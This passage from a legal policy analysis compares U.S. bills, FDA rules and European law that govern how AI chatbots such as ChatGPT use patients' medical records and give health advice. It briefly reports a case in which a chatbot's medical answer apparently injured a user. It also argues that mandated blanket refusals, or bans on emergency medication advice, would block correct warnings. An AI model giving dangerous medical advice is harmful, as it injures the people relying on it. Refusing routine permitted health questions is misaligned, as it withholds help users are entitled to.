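Courts are also poorly placed to design the remedy. Winters wants ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment. That might have protected him, but it would also block correct warnings, including advice to go to the emergency room. A jury hears from the person an answer injured but not from the people the same product helped, whereas the FDA can weigh both harms and benefits before a device goes on sale.

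But stronger FDA oversight could make it harder for patients to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks most state injury claims over its safety. Devices such as UpDoc that were cleared through the lighter 510(k) process generally do not get this protection. OpenAI has no FDA authorization for ChatGPT, so it cannot use this defense against Winters.

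## Proposals to close the gaps, and how European law compares

Congress could close most of the privacy gaps with a single statute, and members of both parties have proposed several. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire.

OpenAI's change of terms on November 19 is a useful test for these proposals. It lets the company train on conversations about linked records unless the user opts out. No one has shown that OpenAI broke its earlier promise before replacing it, so the FTC would have difficulty acting against the company.

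### A ban on selling health data to brokers

The *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines health data to include "prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system." But the bill mainly regulates data brokers, which sell personal data that they did not collect directly from the people it describes. It would bar brokers from selling or sharing health or location data, and bar other companies from supplying them with it. It makes exceptions for news reporting, uses that HIPAA permits, and disclosures that the person has authorized on a form that meets HIPAA's standard.

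This bill would bar a chatbot company from selling a broker a list of users who had asked about diabetes, but probably not from giving the same list to an advertising platform, because a platform that uses the list to choose who sees an ad is not selling the data. Much of what the FTC accused GoodRx and Hims & Hers of doing would therefore fall outside the bill.

ChatGPT gets linked hospital records from the hospital through b.well, not directly from the patient, so OpenAI would arguably become a data broker if it sold them. The bill exempts companies that pass on data at the person's request, which should protect b.well's ordinary work.

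OpenAI's November change would be legal under this bill, because a company that trains its own model on a conversation is not selling it. If a company changed its terms to allow sales to brokers, the bill would require it to get a signed authorization from each user, even if it had announced the new terms clearly.

The maximum penalty for violations would be 15 percent of the parent company's revenue over the previous year, and individuals could also sue. Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the bill in the U.S. House on June 25, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version on July 13. All the original sponsors are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent, so the bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress.

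### Senator Cassidy's health privacy bill

Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* in November 2025. The bill would protect identifiable information about a person's health or care when it is held by a company that HIPAA doesn't cover, whether or not a doctor created the information. This would include a synced blood test, a pasted medical PDF and a chat about either.

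On July 30, 2026, the committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 22–0. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) explains that this version would bar companies from collecting, using or keeping more health information than reasonably necessary, and would require written authorization to sell it or use it for marketing. People could have their data deleted within 30 days, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*. Companies also could not give health data to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar demand. OpenAI's current terms are looser because they let the company disclose data voluntarily to protect safety.

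HHS would have 18 months to write most of the detailed rules, in consultation with the FTC. The committee also wants binding rules on how much health information companies may use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model (quoted in Budhraja, 2026, *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*). Budhraja, who writes for a health data company, points out that "operate" would cover products already in use. HHS could, for example, limit how much of a patient's file an assistant reads to answer one question. Patients might lose little from such a limit, because clinicians in the Google study found answers based on a short summary about as helpful as answers based on the full notes.

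The bill might have stopped OpenAI's November change, but that would depend on the rules HHS wrote. OpenAI does not need to train on a patient's question about a hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent to answer it. But the bill would also have HHS permit uses that match people's "reasonable expectations." Someone who linked a hospital in July, under OpenAI's promise, would reasonably expect the company not to train on the resulting conversations, while someone who did so in December, after reading the new terms, would have a weaker argument.

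The rules could easily take longer than 18 months. HHS proposed its recent changes to patients' access rights in January 2021 and published the final version in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). Judges can also strike rules down, as a federal judge in Texas did in June 2025 with an HHS rule that gave extra protection to reproductive health records. In the Petrie-Flom Center article, Gary Hsuanyu Liu says he thinks Cassidy's bill would put HHS on firmer ground by giving it explicit authority, but he still expects the agency to write narrow rules that it can defend in court.

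The committee removed a duty that would have applied directly to AI assistants connected to medical records one year after the bill became law, without waiting for HHS to act. Before obtaining records through a patient's right of access, a company would have had to tell the patient in plain language that HIPAA would no longer protect the records and who might receive them next. OpenAI already discloses on a help page that HIPAA does not apply, but a notice before the transfer would also reach people who never open help pages.

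The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy advocacy group, applauded the committee's vote (MLex's *Center for Democracy & Technology applauds US Senate movement on health data* (2026)). The bill went onto the Senate calendar on August 4, and the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* page lists no later action.

### Bills written for chatbots

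The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Jim Justice, would protect users of every age despite its name. A company would need a user's "affirmative consent" to train a model on their information. It would have to request consent in a separate notice and make refusing as easy as agreeing. Continuing to use the chatbot would not count as consent. OpenAI's November terms would not meet this standard because they allow training on users' information by default.

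Kelly and Justice's bill would set stricter limits for conversations about "high-stakes decisions," which include whether to seek care or change a medication. Companies could use or keep these conversations only for limited purposes, such as providing the service or preventing fraud, and the bill has no exception for users who consent to other uses. OpenAI therefore probably could not train on a chat about whether to take a relative's leftover metformin, even with the user's permission, though it could still ask for permission to train on a chat about what "hemoglobin A1c" means.

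The bill would also require chatbots to warn anyone seeking help with a high-stakes decision that the chatbot is not a licensed professional and that no legal privilege protects the conversation. Companies would report "material adverse incidents" each year to the FTC and the National Institutes of Health, which would publish combined figures. The FTC would decide which incidents count, so the value of the figures would depend heavily on its definition.

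One safety provision might backfire. It would bar the chatbot from giving advice about "adjusting, discontinuing, or managing medication" in a medical emergency. Read literally, this could stop it from telling someone with a severe allergic reaction to use their epinephrine injector while waiting for the ambulance. The American Medical Association supports the bill and calls its safeguards "commonsense" in its *National Advocacy Update* (2026).

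The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee, would restrict companies more broadly. It would bar them from selling users' chat logs or using them to target ads, and would require affirmative consent before they train on the logs. Accepting general terms of use would not count as consent, and companies could not charge more or offer worse service to people who refused. The bill counts the chatbot's answers as part of the "chat log," so OpenAI could not treat a reply that repeats the 6.8 percent result as less sensitive than the question.

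Foushee's bill would also bar a chatbot from using personal data that the user did not supply, unless the user had consented and an express request required the data. Records that sync from a hospital probably count as data the user did not supply. If so, OpenAI would have to abandon the default it introduced in September, under which ChatGPT uses newly linked records whenever they seem relevant.

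Users could sue for up to $10,000 per privacy violation. They could also recover losses from an injury caused by using a chatbot, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. Under such a law, Scott Winters would not have to prove that OpenAI was negligent or that ChatGPT was defective, but he would still have to prove that its advice, and not an earlier illness, caused his injuries.

Representative Kevin Mullin's CHATBOT Act is narrower. It would prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed health professionals, according to a statement from his office. Individuals could seek up to $5,000 per violation, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Like California's AB 489, it would not stop a chatbot that is identified as software from recommending a dangerous dose.

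| Bill | Who could enforce it | Stronger state privacy laws | Last known step | OpenAI's November change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Location Data Protection Act | FTC, states, individuals | Stay in force | Sent to committees in June and July 2026 | Allowed |
| Health Information Privacy Reform Act | HHS and FTC | Stay in force | On the Senate calendar since August 4, 2026 | Depends on HHS's rules |
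| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | FTC and states | Stay in force | Introduced in summer 2026 | Needs consent; probably banned for treatment decisions |
| People-First Chatbot Act | FTC, states, individuals | Stay in force | Introduced in summer 2026 | Needs consent |

### The CARIN code

Companies can also voluntarily commit to stricter rules. The best-known code for apps that receive medical records comes from the CARIN Alliance, a group of insurers, health systems, technology companies and patient advocates that promotes access to records. It published the code in 2018 for apps outside HIPAA.

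A company that signs agrees to explain its data practices clearly, get informed consent to them, protect the data, and tell users when its privacy policy changes. Companies can vouch for their own compliance by answering a questionnaire, or seek accreditation from an outside organization, DirectTrust. No law requires a company to sign, and hospitals cannot insist on it. HHS has encouraged insurers to ask app companies about their privacy practices and to warn members about companies that don't answer.

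The FTC could enforce the code through Section 5 by treating a company's public claim to follow it as a promise to consumers. The agency has done this with other voluntary programs. Its 2021 complaint against Flo, for example, accused the company of violating the principles of Privacy Shield, a program that American companies joined to receive personal data from Europe.

If a company had signed the CARIN code and then changed its terms to allow training on health conversations, it would have to tell its users and get consent from any who had not already agreed to training. If it revised its privacy policy without telling them, the FTC would have a much simpler case than it has against a company that never signed. But the company could leave the code before making the change. The FTC would then have a good argument about data already collected under the code and a poor one about new conversations.

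### Whether to extend HIPAA itself

Congress could instead make AI companies follow HIPAA whenever they hold medical records. A blood test result would keep the same protection when it moved from the hospital to the app, and the company would have to follow HIPAA's Security Rule.

Some privacy advocates are wary of extending HIPAA, partly because it gives the organizations it covers a lot of freedom. An AI company could argue that training a better health assistant is one of the "health care operations" that need no permission from patients, or it could remove the identifiers and train on what remains. A simple extension of HIPAA might therefore restrict training less than Washington's My Health My Data Act already does.

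In 2021 the Center for Democracy and Technology and the eHealth Initiative, a health industry group, proposed that companies should generally collect and use health data only as far as necessary for the product a person had asked for. The two groups did not want to rely mainly on consent, because few people read privacy policies or can realistically negotiate them. A patient frightened by a biopsy report will probably accept almost any terms to get it explained. Under such a limit, OpenAI could not gain the right to train on that patient's conversation just by rewording its terms.

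The main drawback of strict limits is that they could block useful work. If a model kept misreading kidney tests, its developer might need to review real conversations to find the cause. Congress could allow this with an exception for safety testing, like the one in Foushee's bill.

Extending HIPAA to a general-purpose chatbot would also raise a practical problem. An organization that does both medical and other work can choose to apply HIPAA only to its health care units. That option might have suited the separate health space OpenAI launched in January, but OpenAI dropped the separation in July. The company would have to restore it or follow HIPAA throughout the product.

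App makers have reason to fear that stricter privacy rules will make records harder to get. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Bill to Expand Federal Oversight of Consumer Health Data* predicted that the original version of Cassidy's bill would reshape the right of access. Under that version, patients would have needed to complete a full HIPAA authorization to have records sent to an outside app, and the hospital could have demanded payment in advance. HIPAA's fee limits would have covered transfers to the hospital's own app but not to an independent one. HHS's November rule, by contrast, makes transfers to outside apps free.

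Liu writes that the committee's version would change nothing on the hospital side, which would mean it no longer includes these conditions. He slightly overstates this, since the AI rules would also cover records that HIPAA protects. But Congress can protect privacy and preserve access by regulating what an app does with a record without changing the hospital's duty to send it.

### Privacy law in Europe

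The European Union already protects health data regardless of who holds it, so the 6.8 percent result has the same protection in the hospital's system, in ChatGPT and in a pasted PDF. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, bans the use of health data without a specific exception. For a consumer chatbot, the most realistic exception is the user's explicit consent. In October 2024 the EU's highest court held that even an online order for a nonprescription medicine can reveal health data.

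The GDPR would make OpenAI's November change much harder to defend. Users must agree to each specific purpose, so a patient who asks for an explanation of a blood test has not agreed to let OpenAI train a model on the results. A setting that OpenAI switches on by default does not count as consent either. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Individuals who prove they suffered distress can claim compensation for it, which Washington's act excludes. Companies generally have 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

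European users have less protection than this suggests. OpenAI has trained on ordinary consumer chats in Europe unless users opted out, relying on its "legitimate interests" instead of their consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough under the GDPR for health data, so a blood test pasted into an ordinary chat creates a legal problem that regulators have not clearly resolved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR for AI development, including for sensitive data that remains in training sets after a company has tried to remove it.

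### Medical advice in Europe

European law does much less to fix the gap in oversight of medical advice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Authorities judge that purpose mainly from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. The FDA can also consider what a company knows about how people use its product. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis may therefore carry even more weight in Europe than in the United States.

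Europe is stricter than the United States once a maker claims a medical purpose. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that advises doctors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks prescriptions against a patient's data for dangerous drug combinations and excessive doses can be a medical device. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs review by an independent body before sale.

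The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, leaves most of the gap open. It sets strict requirements for AI in medical devices that need such a review, including risk management and human oversight. These requirements do not yet apply. Legislators set them to begin in August 2027, and the Commission has proposed delaying this to August 2028. The act also classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, but that category again depends on what the maker intends, and legislators seem to have had emergency services in mind.

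Some parts of the AI Act do apply to general-purpose chatbots. Companies must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. These rules don't require OpenAI to publish how often ChatGPT tells someone with a medical emergency to wait.

A new EU directive on product liability may soon make lawsuits easier for injured Europeans. It covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, a question American courts have not settled. But it does not treat information as a product, so a company could still argue that its chatbot's bad advice is more like the contents of a book than a software fault.

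### Access to records and where the assistants are available

The EU is also making records easier for patients to get. The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, will give people free electronic access to their records in a common format. Member states must make patient summaries and prescriptions available by March 2029, and lab results and medical images by March 2031. Patients could then upload the files to a chatbot, as Americans do with PDFs from a hospital portal.

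The same regulation will let companies apply to train AI on health data without each patient's consent. They will need a permit from a public body and must work in a secure computing environment. Patients can opt out, and companies may not use the data for advertising. A public authority will decide on the conditions for this training, whereas OpenAI set its own in November.

For now, the main American products do not connect to European hospital records. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from its January launch and offered hospital links only in the United States. Anthropic also limited its HealthEx connection to American subscribers. Privacy law is one likely reason, but both companies also depend on services that connect to American hospitals. A patient in Berlin can still paste an A1c result into an ordinary chat and ask whether to start taking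 metformin.
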